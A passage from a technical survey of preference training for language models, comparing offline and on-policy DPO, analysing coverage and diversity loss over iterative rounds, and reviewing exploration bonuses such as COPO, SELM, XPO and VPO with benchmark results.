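To reach an error of $\varepsilon$, a method that samples only from the starting policy needs at least about $C/\varepsilon^2$ pairs in the worst case. On-policy DPO needs batches of about $\max(R^2/\varepsilon^2,\, C)$ pairs for about $\ln(R/\varepsilon)$ rounds. With $C = 10{,}000$, $R = 5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, and no constants:

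- Offline: 10,000 / 0.01 = 1,000,000 pairs.
- On-policy: the larger of 2,500 and 10,000, times ln 50 or 3.9 rounds, which is about 39,000 pairs.

At an error of 0.01, the offline requirement rises to 100 million. The on-policy batch grows to 250,000, for a total of about 1.6 million.

These numbers leave out very large constants, so they are unsuitable as a labelling budget. In one version of the proof, the factor that multiplies $C$ in the batch threshold is at least $52\,e^4 d^2$, where $d$ is the number of features. With ten features, that is more than 280,000. The calculation shows how the two requirements grow as the error shrinks, but little about their actual size.

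The proof also relies on several assumptions:

- **The policy.** It is a linear softmax policy, with fixed features, and some setting of its weights reproduces the target exactly.
- **The labels.** Judges choose with exactly the odds of the Bradley-Terry model. If a judge has other preferences, training converges to those.
- **The prompts.** They come from one fixed distribution, so the theorem concerns response coverage only.
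- **The batches.** They are large enough, and the target policy's responses vary in every feature direction.

Whether a model can represent every policy matters in practice. In Gopalan and colleagues' example of one that cannot, DPO would have succeeded if most comparisons had been between the first and second responses. Each new round changes which pairs are compared, so it might help or harm such a model.

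### Tests on language models

Kim and colleagues first tested the idea on summaries of Reddit posts. A small Pythia model wrote two summaries per post, a larger reward model labelled them, and training ran for five rounds. For comparison, they trained the same model for five passes over the first round's pairs. The on-policy model improved steadily, while the offline model levelled off early and got worse after the first pass. The result was consistent over five runs.

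The general chat model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, trained on UltraFeedback prompts. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 and scores on six benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning.

| | Base model | Offline, 3 epochs | On-policy, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 31.97 | 41.26 | 39.83 | 43.16 | **45.44** |
| MMLU | 66.76 | **67.14** | 66.84 | 66.92 | 67.13 |
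| ARC | 62.54 | **65.61** | 63.48 | 64.16 | 64.51 |
| TruthfulQA | 52.46 | **57.16** | 53.62 | 54.87 | 55.54 |
| GSM8K | 75.89 | 76.50 | 76.80 | **77.41** | 77.33 |
| Winogrande | 75.53 | 75.77 | 75.77 | **76.40** | 76.32 |
| HellaSwag | 78.91 | 80.18 | 79.71 | 80.21 | **80.47** |

Offline training scored more than a point higher on both ARC and TruthfulQA. Its 0.01-point lead on MMLU is negligible. Offline training also produced the best score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. That score, 78.01, came from a variant of DPO that learns from the reward model's estimated probabilities instead of binary labels. So the advantage of fresh responses appears mainly in chat quality, which the reward model was scoring.

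In the summarisation test, the on-policy model trained on five times as many labelled pairs as the offline model, which trained on the same pairs five times. The difference between the curves combines the effect of fresher responses with the effect of more labels. A fairer test would have trained the offline model on five batches drawn from the starting policy.

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, varied how often the model that writes the responses is updated to match the one in training. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with a program to check mathematics answers and a reward model to score chat responses.

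| New responses from the updated model | Math500 accuracy | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.4% | 32.0% |
| Never (offline) | 53.7% | 39.4% |
| Every 100 steps | 58.9% | – |
| Every 10 steps | 57.2% | 61.1% |
| Every 5 steps | – | 58.5% |
| Every step | 58.7% | 62.8% |

Occasionally replacing the model that generates responses worked about as well as replacing it at every step, and it lets developers generate and judge many responses in parallel. The chat runs used only 1,000 prompts, repeated many times, so the large gain came from new responses rather than new prompts.

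In the same experiment, training on chat prompts alone lowered accuracy on Math500 from 47.4% to 35.0%, even with fresh responses. Training on both kinds of prompt raised it to 57.3% and gave an AlpacaEval score of 65.6%, slightly higher than with chat prompts alone.

Fresh responses also help little if the reward model cannot score them accurately. Sun, Zhang and colleagues compared offline and online training, using the same large reward model and four responses per prompt. The 8-billion-parameter model's win rate over its starting point was 70.2% with offline training and 78.6% with online training. They then replaced the large reward model with one trained only on the offline pairs, as a developer with a fixed set of human labels would have to do. The online win rate fell to 57.3%, well below the offline result. During training, the new reward model's scores kept rising while the original's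 fell. On-policy sampling moves responses away from the data used to train such a reward model, so the coverage of that data limits online training.

### Responses from other models

The meaning of "offline" varies between experiments. Kim and colleagues' summarisation baseline used old responses from the model's own starting point. UltraFeedback and the 30-model pool of *ActiveUltraFeedback* contain responses from other models, many of them stronger than the one being trained. These responses can cover answers that the model itself would almost never write.

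In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice...?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) tried every order of the two sources over two rounds. They used UltraFeedback prompts and had one preference model label all the pairs. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

| First round | Second round | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
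| Other models | None | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
| Own responses | None | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| Other models | Other models | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
| Other models | Own responses | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |
| Own responses | Other models | 36.4% | 22.2% | 5.7% |
| Own responses | Own responses | 44.5% | 19.2% | 5.6% |

Llama, which had already been trained extensively as an assistant, learned most from its own responses. Zephyr, which had only had supervised fine-tuning, did best when it learned first from other models' responses and then from its own. Phi-2, the smallest model, hardly learned from either, and the differences between its results are too small to interpret.

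This is consistent with the coverage threshold. A weak model rarely writes a good answer, so a first batch of its own responses contains few useful comparisons. Other models' responses can supply them, and once the weak model has trained on those comparisons, its own responses become worth labelling.

To find out whether variety or quality made the difference, Sun, Li and colleagues also trained Zephyr on responses from Llama alone, which were better than UltraFeedback's but more alike. In the first round, Llama's responses raised Zephyr's win rate only to 13.5%, no better than Zephyr's own responses did. In the second round, after Zephyr had been trained on UltraFeedback, Llama's responses raised its win rate to 29.3%, compared with 23.8% for further training on UltraFeedback. Variety seems to matter more at first and quality later, although the evidence comes from only one model.

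They also propose a test for when to switch. For each prompt, a judge compares two responses from each source against those from the other, and the model trains on the source that wins more often. Zephyr's own responses won 40% of these comparisons at first and 66% after a round of training on UltraFeedback, which correctly predicted the best order. The test failed once, after a round on Zephyr's own responses, when they won 58% of comparisons but UltraFeedback still gave the larger gain. The test measures only quality, so it cannot detect that a model's responses have become too similar.

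Some developers pair a fixed preferred response from a strong model with a rejected response freshly sampled from the model in training. Pan and colleagues proved that the DPO gradient is then almost the same as that of supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses, with an added penalty for moving away from the reference policy. The fixed responses therefore limit how good the model can become, and renewing the rejected ones does little to raise that limit.

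### How many candidates, and how random

Several of the developers mentioned so far sample more than two responses and pair the best with the worst. In the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report*, the developers sampled four responses per prompt, had a judge model score most of them from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, and paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one.

Sampling more candidates should improve coverage, but the highest- and lowest-reward responses do not always make the best pair. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) increased the number of candidates from 5 to 200 for four models. AlpacaEval scores fluctuated or fell as the number grew when they paired the best response with the worst. They then took 200 responses per prompt, calculated the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the rewards, and trained on every pairing of seven points in the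 distribution: the lowest, the highest, and those nearest to $\mu$, $\mu \pm \sigma$ and $\mu \pm 2\sigma$.

The best choice for the rejected response was usually $\mu - 2\sigma$, not the minimum. Pairing it with $\mu + 2\sigma$ gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct a length-adjusted win rate of 48.2%, about 3 points more than the conventional method. A pair with a small gap, $\mu + 2\sigma$ against $\mu + \sigma$, gave only 34.6%. Xiao and colleagues suspect overfitting, because the pairs of extremes had the lowest training loss but did not produce the best models. Another likely reason is that the model hardly ever writes responses like the worst of 200, so learning to avoid them changes little.

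For smaller budgets, they recommend using the best of all $n$ samples as the preferred response and the worst of five random samples as the rejected one. With this rule, increasing $n$ did improve the models, up to a point. They describe the worst of five as a substitute for $\mu - 2\sigma$, but if rewards are normally distributed, it averages only $\mu - 1.2\sigma$. Avoiding the lowest-reward sample may therefore matter more than exactly where the rejected response falls in the reward distribution.

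The sampling temperature $T$ also affects which responses the model produces. Each token's probability is raised to the power $1/T$, and the results are rescaled to sum to 1. At a temperature of 0.8, a token with a 10% chance against a single alternative drops to 6%. A response that depends on five such tokens becomes about 13 times rarer, so even a modest reduction in temperature can remove unusual responses from the data. Xiao and colleagues sampled at 0.8, Kim and colleagues at 0.9 for summaries, and the *LLM-jp-4* developers at 1.0. Each used one setting to build the pairs, so their results do not show which is best. In the theory, responses are sampled from the policy's unmodified distribution, which corresponds to a temperature of 1.

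### Batch sizes and a designed mix

The recursion for the error also affects how labels should be spread over rounds. The batch needed to shrink the error by a given factor is proportional to $C(r)/r^2$. With the curve used earlier, this ratio is 400 at an error of 5, falls to 16 at 2.5 and 6 at 1, then rises to 120 at 0.1. Early rounds need many pairs because coverage is poor, and the last round does because shrinking an already small error takes more data. Kim and colleagues prove that if $C$ grows fast enough with $r$, batches can shrink exponentially over about $\ln R$ rounds before a large final one. The total is then close to the sum of the first and last batches. Their experiments used batches of equal size, so this schedule is still a theoretical suggestion.

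They also propose a way to avoid depending on the starting policy's coverage. Half of each batch comes from the current policy, as usual. The other half comes from an optimal experimental design, a distribution chosen to minimize the largest uncertainty score.

In the earlier example with 99 politeness pairs and one threat pair, if $V$ is averaged over the pairs and the small term $\gamma I$ is left out, the squared uncertainty score is about 1 for a politeness pair and 100 for a threat pair. If half of the pairs differ in politeness and half in threats, both scores are 2. Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that with $d$ features, the distribution of pairs that minimizes the largest squared score brings it down to exactly $d$.

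Preference data need an extra step because they only provide information about differences between responses to the same prompt. Kim and colleagues find the best distribution of responses for each prompt, subtract its average features, and then find the best distribution of prompts. The largest squared score is then at most $d^2$. Unlike ordinary on-policy sampling, the method also chooses prompts, so it can collect labels for situations that are rare in normal use.

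With this mix, two rounds are enough, each with about $dR^2/\varepsilon^2$ pairs. For ten features and the values used before, that is 25,000 pairs per round, or 50,000 in total, compared with 39,000 for plain on-policy DPO. Doubling $C$ to 20,000 would raise the total for plain on-policy DPO to about 78,000 but would not change the total for the mix. The two results define error slightly differently, because the one for the mix gives little weight to directions in which the target's responses hardly vary.

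The design is hard to compute. It requires solving a problem over all possible responses for every prompt, then obtaining the responses the solution specifies. The paper's experiments do not include this sampler. A developer could approximate it by choosing from a pool of already generated responses, but the guarantee would then not cover responses outside the pool.

### How rounds can narrow coverage

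Repeatedly generating new responses improves coverage of the target policy specifically. If that policy is narrow, a model can cover it better with each round while losing coverage of everything else.

The optimal policy under the usual objective is narrow. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) shows that, with two possible responses, this policy gives each a probability proportional to its reference probability times $p^{1/\beta}$, where $p$ is the share of judges who prefer it. Suppose the reference policy writes the friendly and curt notes equally often, and two thirds of judges prefer the friendly one. With β at 1, the optimal policy writes the friendly note two thirds of the time. With β at 0.1, a common setting, the odds become $2^{10}$ to 1, and it writes the friendly note 99.9% of the time. At the same β, a 55–45 preference becomes an 88–12 split.

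At the start, the average coverage ratio is about 2 both for this target and for a policy that always writes curt notes. Once training reaches the target, the ratio is 1 for the target and about 1,000 for the curt policy. This is harmless if the judge was right about every situation. But if the developer later learns that some users prefer curt notes, the model's own samples will contain almost none to compare.

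The choice of reference policy can make the narrowing worse. Many iterative schemes use the latest policy as the next reference. Kim and colleagues show what this does in REBEL, a method that fits the policy's implicit rewards to differences in a reward model's scores. If every round is solved exactly, the policy after $K$ rounds is

$$\pi_K(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{K r(x,y)/\beta}$$

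Each round multiplies in the same reward again, so five rounds with β at 1 lead to the same policy as one round with β at 0.2. The KL penalty limits each step but not the total distance. DPO has the same problem if the reference moves. For the friendly and curt notes, with β at 1:

| Round | Friendly notes | Pairs that contain two different notes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 67% | 44% |
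| 2 | 80% | 32% |
| 3 | 89% | 20% |
| 4 | 94% | 11% |
| 5 | 97% | 6% |

If the original policy were the reference throughout, the figures would stay at 67% and 44%. The last column shows how this harms later data collection. Two identical notes have $z = 0$ and add nothing to the matrix $V$, so by the fifth round 94% of the labelling budget would be wasted. A completely deterministic policy would produce no comparisons.

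Longer responses rarely match word for word, but the judge can still rate them equally. In Lanchantin and colleagues' mathematics runs, roughly half the prompts in each batch produced no preference pair because the sampled answers were all right or all wrong.

In Kim and colleagues' chat experiment, REBEL's length-adjusted win rate over five rounds was 40.8%, 43.0%, 43.8%, 43.6% and 42.9%. They then subtracted from each reward part of what the policy had already learned:

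$$\hat r_k(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta_c \ln\frac{\pi_k(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

With this correction, the win rate rose every round, from 39.0% to 44.1%. They predicted this pattern, but REBEL's decline from its peak is only 0.9 points. Lanchantin and colleagues report standard errors of 1.0 to 1.7 points on the same benchmark, so the decline could be due to chance.

Other results suggest that a fixed reference is not always the best choice. Sun, Zhang and colleagues replaced the reference in each of three rounds, and their 70-billion-parameter model kept improving until it beat the starting model on 93.8% of AlpacaEval prompts. In their mathematics runs, Lanchantin and colleagues found that response length and quality were more likely to collapse with a fixed reference. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* argues for updating both the reference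 and the source of responses, because this moves training towards regions with higher rewards. However, *TPMM-DPO* (2026) points out that if noisy labels have pushed a policy in the wrong direction, using it as the next reference builds the error into the next round's objective.

Part of the disagreement is about the goal. Updating the reference is a reasonable way to maximise a trusted reward over a few rounds, and it will improve win rates. However, a model can have a high win rate while giving everyone the same answer. A developer who wants the policy to keep reflecting a range of preferences should hold the reference fixed or subtract what the policy has already learned, and measure diversity separately.

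### Measured losses of diversity

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured output diversity across the training stages of Olmo 3, whose developers published the model after each stage. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks and calculated the average distance between the answers' embeddings. The table shows how much of the base model's diversity each stage removed or restored.

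| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons at length first) | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | – | – | −7% | 93% |

DPO removed much more diversity from the Instruct version than from the Think version, because supervised fine-tuning on the output of two teacher models had already removed most of the Think version's diversity. On a few mathematics and code tasks, DPO even restored a little.

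The wording of answers stayed as varied as before, or became more so, while their meaning became less varied. A check that counts distinct words would have missed this loss. Some of the loss was desirable because it came from wrong answers disappearing. Among correct answers alone, 83% of the loss remained on a test of following precise instructions, but only 38% on a set of programming problems.

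Olmo 3's DPO stage is a single pass over pairs collected in advance, so these figures do not show what happens over several rounds. The best evidence on that is a small experiment in *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which prompted Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 10,000 times to invent a person with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation, in a fixed format. Diversity is the number of different values for each attribute divided by the number of valid outputs, averaged over the three attributes.

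| Training | Diversity | Valid outputs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.1% | 45.5% |
| Offline DPO | 20.4% | 99.3% |
| Online DPO | 8.5% | 100.0% |
| Offline DivPO | 45.0% | 98.7% |
| Online DivPO | 54.1% | 99.8% |

The first two rows are not quite comparable, because the untrained model produced fewer than half as many valid outputs as offline DPO, and a larger set of outputs contains more repeats. In absolute terms, offline DPO gave about 2,000 different values per attribute and the untrained model about 1,100. The comparison between offline and online DPO does not have this problem, and it shows a drop from about 2,000 different values to 850. In online training, the model learns from its own output, so the training data become less varied as its responses do. Training on a single prompt probably exaggerates the effect.

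### Keeping varied responses in the data

The last two rows of the table show a remedy that changes only the choice of pairs. Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO) works as follows for each prompt:

1. Sample a set of responses and score them with a reward model.
2. Put those whose scores are close to the highest in one group and those close to the lowest in another. A setting, ρ, says how close, as a percentage of the range.
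3. Prefer the most unusual response in the high group, and reject the most typical one in the low group.
4. Train with the ordinary DPO loss.

"Unusual" can mean that the model gives the response a low probability, that the response contains rare words, or that a judge model rates it as different. If the friendly note and the offer of a dog trainer both score well, ordinary DPO prefers whichever scores slightly higher, while DivPO prefers the offer because the model seldom writes it. When the task was to invent people, all valid outputs counted as equally good, so most pairs contrasted a rare output with a common one.

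The gain in diversity was smaller but still large when the reward was subjective. In one task, models suggested five words for a story with a given title. With ρ at 30%, DivPO's suggestions were 74.6% more diverse than DPO's, and their average reward was 6.4% lower. Raising ρ increased diversity further but also lowered quality further. In the task of inventing people, sampling the original model at a higher temperature reduced quality sharply, so it was no substitute for DivPO.

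The reward model may also have misjudged an unusual response with a high score, since it has probably seen few like it. *DIVE* (2025) reports a related problem in iterative self-improvement, where choosing responses for diversity alone made the model less accurate, apparently because it favoured poor outliers. Its method therefore removes the most extreme outliers in an embedding space, then picks a varied set from the rest. In preliminary experiments, variety among the responses used for training mattered more than variety in the whole pool.

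Other remedies change the objective. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* proposes Soft Preference Learning, which splits the KL penalty into two separately weighted parts, one that rewards varied output and one that keeps the policy close to the reference. A developer can then preserve variety without also holding the model closer to the reference. Lanchantin and colleagues tried a simpler version in their mathematics runs, adding a reward for spreading probability over more tokens, but they could not keep the spread stable during online training at any strength they tried.

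DivPO and DIVE can select only from responses the model has already generated. If the offer of a dog trainer appears once in a million samples, a set of 100 will almost certainly not include it, however the developer chooses the pairs.

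## Rewarding exploration in the training objective

An exploration term changes the training objective, before anyone chooses pairs, so that the model becomes more likely to write responses about which the data provide little information. A judge can then compare some of these responses in the next round. Without such a term, new kinds of response appear only through random sampling, which Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) call "passive exploration" in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*.

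### Acting on the best case

Most exploration terms follow a principle called optimism under uncertainty, which is to act as if a poorly known response were as good as the data allow, then collect labels to check. Suppose the friendly note to the neighbour has an estimated reward of 2, give or take 0.2, while the offer to pay for a dog trainer has an estimated reward of 1, give or take 2. At best the friendly note is worth 2.2 and the offer 3, so the model should write the offer. If judges like it, the model has found a better response. If they don't, the offer's estimate might settle at 0.5, give or take 0.3, and the model returns to the friendly note after using only a few labels.

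A pessimistic method would compare the worst cases, 1.8 and −1, and stay with the friendly note. This is sensible with a fixed dataset because nobody will correct a wrong guess, whereas optimism makes sense only while a judge is still available to do so.

Bai and colleagues turn this into a formula for rewards that are weighted sums of fixed features, $\phi(x,y)^\top\theta$. Let $\hat\theta$ be the weights that best fit the labelled pairs, and let $M$ be the average of the outer products $zz^\top$ plus a small multiple of the identity matrix, which is the matrix $V$ from the discussion of coverage on a different scale. A known theorem says that, with high probability, the true weights lie in the confidence set

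$$\Theta = \Big\{\theta : \sqrt{(\theta-\hat\theta)^\top M\,(\theta-\hat\theta)} \le \xi\Big\}$$

where $\xi$ depends on the number of pairs and features. This set is an ellipsoid, narrow in directions along which many pairs differ and wide in the others. If $\bar\phi_\pi$ is the average feature vector of a policy's responses, the most favourable weights in the set give the policy an average reward of

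$$\max_{\theta\in\Theta}\ \bar\phi_\pi^\top\theta \;=\; \bar\phi_\pi^\top\hat\theta \;+\; \xi\sqrt{\bar\phi_\pi^\top M^{-1}\bar\phi_\pi}$$

By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, no weights in the set can give a value above the right-hand side, and one point on the ellipsoid's surface reaches it. The first term is the ordinary estimate, and the second is the upper-confidence term, the earlier uncertainty score multiplied by $\xi$.

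To prove that this works, suppose we choose the policy with the highest optimistic value after subtracting the usual KL penalty. Its optimistic value is at least the best policy's optimistic value, which is at least the best policy's true value. The chosen policy therefore falls short of the best one by no more than the gap between its optimistic and true values, which is at most $2\xi$ times its uncertainty score. So the chosen policy can be much worse than the best one only if we are uncertain about its responses, and labelling those responses then lowers the score.

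Regret is the sum of the shortfalls over $T$ rounds. Bai and colleagues prove that with one new pair per round, regret grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$, so the average shortfall shrinks as $1/\sqrt{T}$. The bound also contains a factor of about $e^B$, where $B$ limits the length of the weight vector, and this factor is about 150 when $B = 5$.

### COPO and its bonus

Count-based Online Preference Optimization (COPO), the method that Bai and colleagues built on this theory, uses the special case in which the uncertainty score depends only on $N(x,y)$, a count of how often a prompt-response pair has occurred. COPO maximises

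$$-\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi) \;+\; \alpha\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_t,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac{1}{\sqrt{N(x,y)+\lambda}}\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}_t$ is the current round's data, $\alpha$ sets the strength of the bonus, and $\lambda$ keeps it finite for pairs that have never occurred. With $\lambda = 1$, the bonus is 1 for a new response, 0.5 after three occurrences and 0.1 after 99.

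The average bonus is generally larger than the uncertainty score, although Bai and colleagues present the two as equal. If a policy writes four new notes equally often and $\lambda$ is 1, the score is 0.5 and the average bonus is 1. The overestimate keeps the method optimistic but exaggerates the uncertainty of policies with varied output.

Suppose, as before, that the model keeps a separate score for each note. The bonus then pushes each score up or down by the note's probability times the difference between its bonus and the average bonus, which is 0.22 here:

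| Note | Probability | Count | Bonus | Push on score (times α) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly | 0.6 | 99 | 0.1 | −0.072 |
| Curt | 0.3 | 24 | 0.2 | −0.006 |
| Offer of a trainer | 0.1 | 0 | 1.0 | +0.078 |

Most of the probability that the offer gains comes from the friendly note. But if the model wrote the offer only once in a million samples, the push toward it would be smaller than one millionth. The bonus can make an uncommon response common over several rounds, but it has little effect on one the model almost never produces.

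### Counting with coin flips

Language models rarely write the same long response twice, so a literal count of each response would nearly always be zero or one. COPO instead estimates a pseudo-count, which also rises when similar responses occur. It estimates this with a coin-flipping network, a method that Lobel, Bagaria and Konidaris published in 2023 for reinforcement learning.

Each time a response occurs, flip a coin and record +1 or −1. After $m$ occurrences, let $z$ be the average of the flips. Its expected square is

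$$\mathbb{E}[z^2] = \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j}\mathbb{E}[c_i c_j] = \frac{m}{m^2} = \frac{1}{m}$$

because two different flips are independent and their product averages zero, while each flip multiplied by itself is 1. Four visits can be checked by hand. Of the 16 possible sequences, two give an average of ±1, eight give ±½ and six give 0. The expected square is therefore 2/16 × 1 + 8/16 × 1/4 = 1/4. Its square root, ½, is the bonus for four visits when $\lambda$ is zero.

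A single coin is too noisy to be useful, since its squared average after four visits has a standard deviation of 0.31. Flipping 20 coins at each visit and taking the mean of their squared averages reduces the standard deviation to 0.07.

A small network learns to predict the flips from the language model's last internal vector for the prompt and response, so no table of past responses is needed. Fair coin flips are unpredictable, so the prediction with the lowest squared error is the average of the flips recorded for that input. The squared length of the network's output, divided by the number of coins, estimates $1/N$. The language model stays frozen while the network trains, which keeps the computation low.

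The network's hidden layers have only 32 and 20 units. This small size is probably an advantage, because a large network could memorise the flips for every response and give each a count of one, while a small one has to average over similar responses. Similarity here depends on the language model's internal vectors. The training loss does not determine the network's output for inputs unlike its training data, so a new response could produce an output near zero and look very familiar.

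### Lowering familiar responses

Three methods published in May 2024 explore without counting anything. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Exploring Language Models*, introduced SELM, Xie and colleagues introduced XPO, and Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, introduced VPO. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) gives their common form: choose the reward function $r$ that maximises

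$$-\mathcal{L}(r) + \alpha\,\max_{\pi} J(r,\pi)$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly $r$ fits the labels and $J$ is the RLHF objective under $r$. Among reward functions that fit equally well, this favours the one that promises the best achievable result.

Taken literally, the formula has a loophole. Adding ten points to the reward of every note changes no prediction but raises $J$ by ten, so the bonus could grow forever without affecting the policy. Cen and colleagues close the loophole by requiring the average reward to be zero under a fixed calibration policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{cal}}$. For the policy $\pi_r$ that is optimal for $r$, the difference $r - \beta\log(\pi_r/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ is the same for every response to a prompt, so its average is the same whichever policy writes the responses. Averaging over the calibration policy removes the reward and leaves

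$$\max_\pi J(r,\pi) = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho,\;y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{cal}}}\big[\log\pi_r(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

Maximising this means giving low probability to the calibration policy's responses. SELM and XPO reach nearly the same term by other routes:

| Method | Term added to the DPO loss | Responses it lowers |
|---|---|---|
| SELM | $\alpha\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[\log\pi(y\mid x)]$ | Those of the reference policy, which SELM renews each round |
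| XPO | $\alpha\sum_i\log\pi(\tilde y_i\mid x_i)$ | Stored samples $\tilde y_i$ from the original reference policy |
| VPO | $\alpha\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{cal}}}[\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)]$ | Those of the calibration policy |

Policies A and B from the earlier example show the intended effect. They fit the data equally well, but B writes the third note, which no judge has seen, 91% of the time. The average in SELM's term is −0.87 for A and −3.13 for B. Lower is better, so the term favours B. The judge will therefore soon see many notes of the third kind, whether that is the offer of a trainer or the threat.

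Nothing in the formula stops the shift at 91%, because the loss falls without limit as the probabilities of the two familiar notes shrink in a fixed ratio. The theorems on SELM and XPO avoid this by assuming a limit on how far any probability can move from its reference value. In practice, $\alpha$ has to be small.

However, training may not find policy B. With a separate score for each note, SELM's term pushes a note's score by $\alpha\beta(\pi - \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. This is zero at the start of a round, when the two policies are equal, and afterwards it amplifies the changes DPO has made. When the two compared notes began at 49.5% each, DPO lowered the third note's probability from 1% to 0.9%, and the term would lower it further. When the notes began at 5%, 90% and 5%, one DPO step doubled the third note's probability, and the term would raise it further. So the term can encourage or discourage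 an unseen response, depending on where training starts.

Estimating the term from samples changes this a little. SELM draws one response per prompt and lowers its probability, even if the judge has just ranked it best. Every other response gains probability in proportion to its current probability, so very rare responses still gain almost nothing.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues argue that the term lowers the probability of less promising responses. They prove that it lowers the probability of responses from a policy that minimises the implicit reward under a KL penalty. But that policy is the reference policy, whatever the model's weights. The theorem therefore restates what the term does, without showing that the responses it makes less likely are poor.

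### What the theorems guarantee

Xie and colleagues make the strongest case for deliberate exploration. They construct a problem with only two responses, one of them optimal but very rare under the reference policy. If β is below 0.087, online DPO can stay at least 1/8 short of the best objective value for $\tfrac12 e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds, with one labelled pair per round. That is about 6 rounds when β is 0.05 and about 134,000 when β is 0.01.

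XPO avoids this exponential growth in 1/β. In each round it samples one response from the current policy and one from the fixed reference policy, because drawing both from the current policy can stop the method from exploring. The number of pairs it needs depends on *coverability*, which is the largest density ratio under the data distribution that makes that ratio as small as possible. For the three notes, coverability is at most 3, because a dataset with equal numbers of each gives no policy a ratio above 3. With data from the reference policy, the largest ratio was 100.

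The number of pairs the guarantee requires also grows as $e^{4R_{\max}}$, where $R_{\max}$ is the range of the rewards. A range of 3 gives a factor of about 163,000. Under the Bradley-Terry model, judges nearly always agree when the reward gap is large, so their verdicts give little information about its size. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* aims to remove this factor.

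VPO's regret grows as $\sqrt{T}$ for linear rewards, but its bound includes $e^{C/\beta}$, where $C$ is the maximum length of the weight vector, so the bound is still exponentially large when β is small. SELM's regret bound also grows as $\sqrt{T}$, and its proof uses a technique from XPO. The theorem applies to a version of SELM that is closer to XPO than the one Zhang, Yu and colleagues tested.

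Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, argue that such bonuses fail to encourage exploration. They prove that adding $\max_\pi J$ to the reward-fitting objective leaves the resulting policies unchanged when the penalty is reverse KL. But their lemma omits the calibration step, without which the bonus depends on a shift in rewards that has no effect on the policy. With calibration, the bonus is the expression above, which does differ between policies. It also meets their test of optimism: other things being equal, responses the reference policy rarely generates should get a stronger upward push. The lemma is a good reason to check how an implementation fixes the level of the rewards. Li and colleagues also propose a bonus that depends explicitly on the reference probabilities, and report that its best variant outperformed SELM, XPO and VPO.

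### Results over three rounds

Bai and colleagues compared COPO with online DPO and SELM on two models. In each round, the current model generated one response to each prompt in that round's portion of UltraFeedback. A small reward model ranked this response against the dataset's original preferred and rejected responses, and training used the best and worst of the three. The table gives AlpacaEval 2.0 results after the third round.

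| Model | Method | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | Online DPO | 22.19% | 19.88% | 1,717 |
| Zephyr-7B | SELM | 24.25% | 21.05% | 1,694 |
| Zephyr-7B | COPO | 26.91% | 23.60% | 1,739 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Online DPO | 33.17% | 32.18% | 1,930 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | SELM | 34.67% | 34.78% | 1,948 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | COPO | 35.54% | 32.94% | 1,930 |

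COPO had the highest length-controlled win rate on both models, but its raw win rate on Llama 3 was below SELM's. On Zephyr, its responses grew from 1,633 to 1,739 characters over the three rounds, and its length-controlled win rate fell from 27.21% to 26.91% in the last round. Bai and colleagues suspect that the bonus encourages length, since a response can count as new just because it is longer. COPO also scored highest on MT-Bench, beating SELM by about 0.2 points on Zephyr and 0.1 on Llama 3.

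The benefit of exploration should appear in later rounds, because in the first round every method learns from responses by the same starting model and a bonus cannot yet have improved the data. The next table shows each method's lead over online DPO in length-controlled win rate. XPO's tests used a different version of Llama 3 and different prompts.

| Method and model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
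|---|---|---|---|
| SELM, Zephyr | −0.01 | −0.28 | +2.06 |
| SELM, Llama 3 | +0.20 | −0.38 | +1.50 |
| XPO, Llama 3 | −1.13 | +0.97 | +2.02 |
| VPO, Zephyr | +2.00 | −0.28 | −0.04 |
| COPO, Zephyr | +5.90 | +5.09 | +4.72 |
| COPO, Llama 3 | +2.79 | +0.39 | +2.37 |

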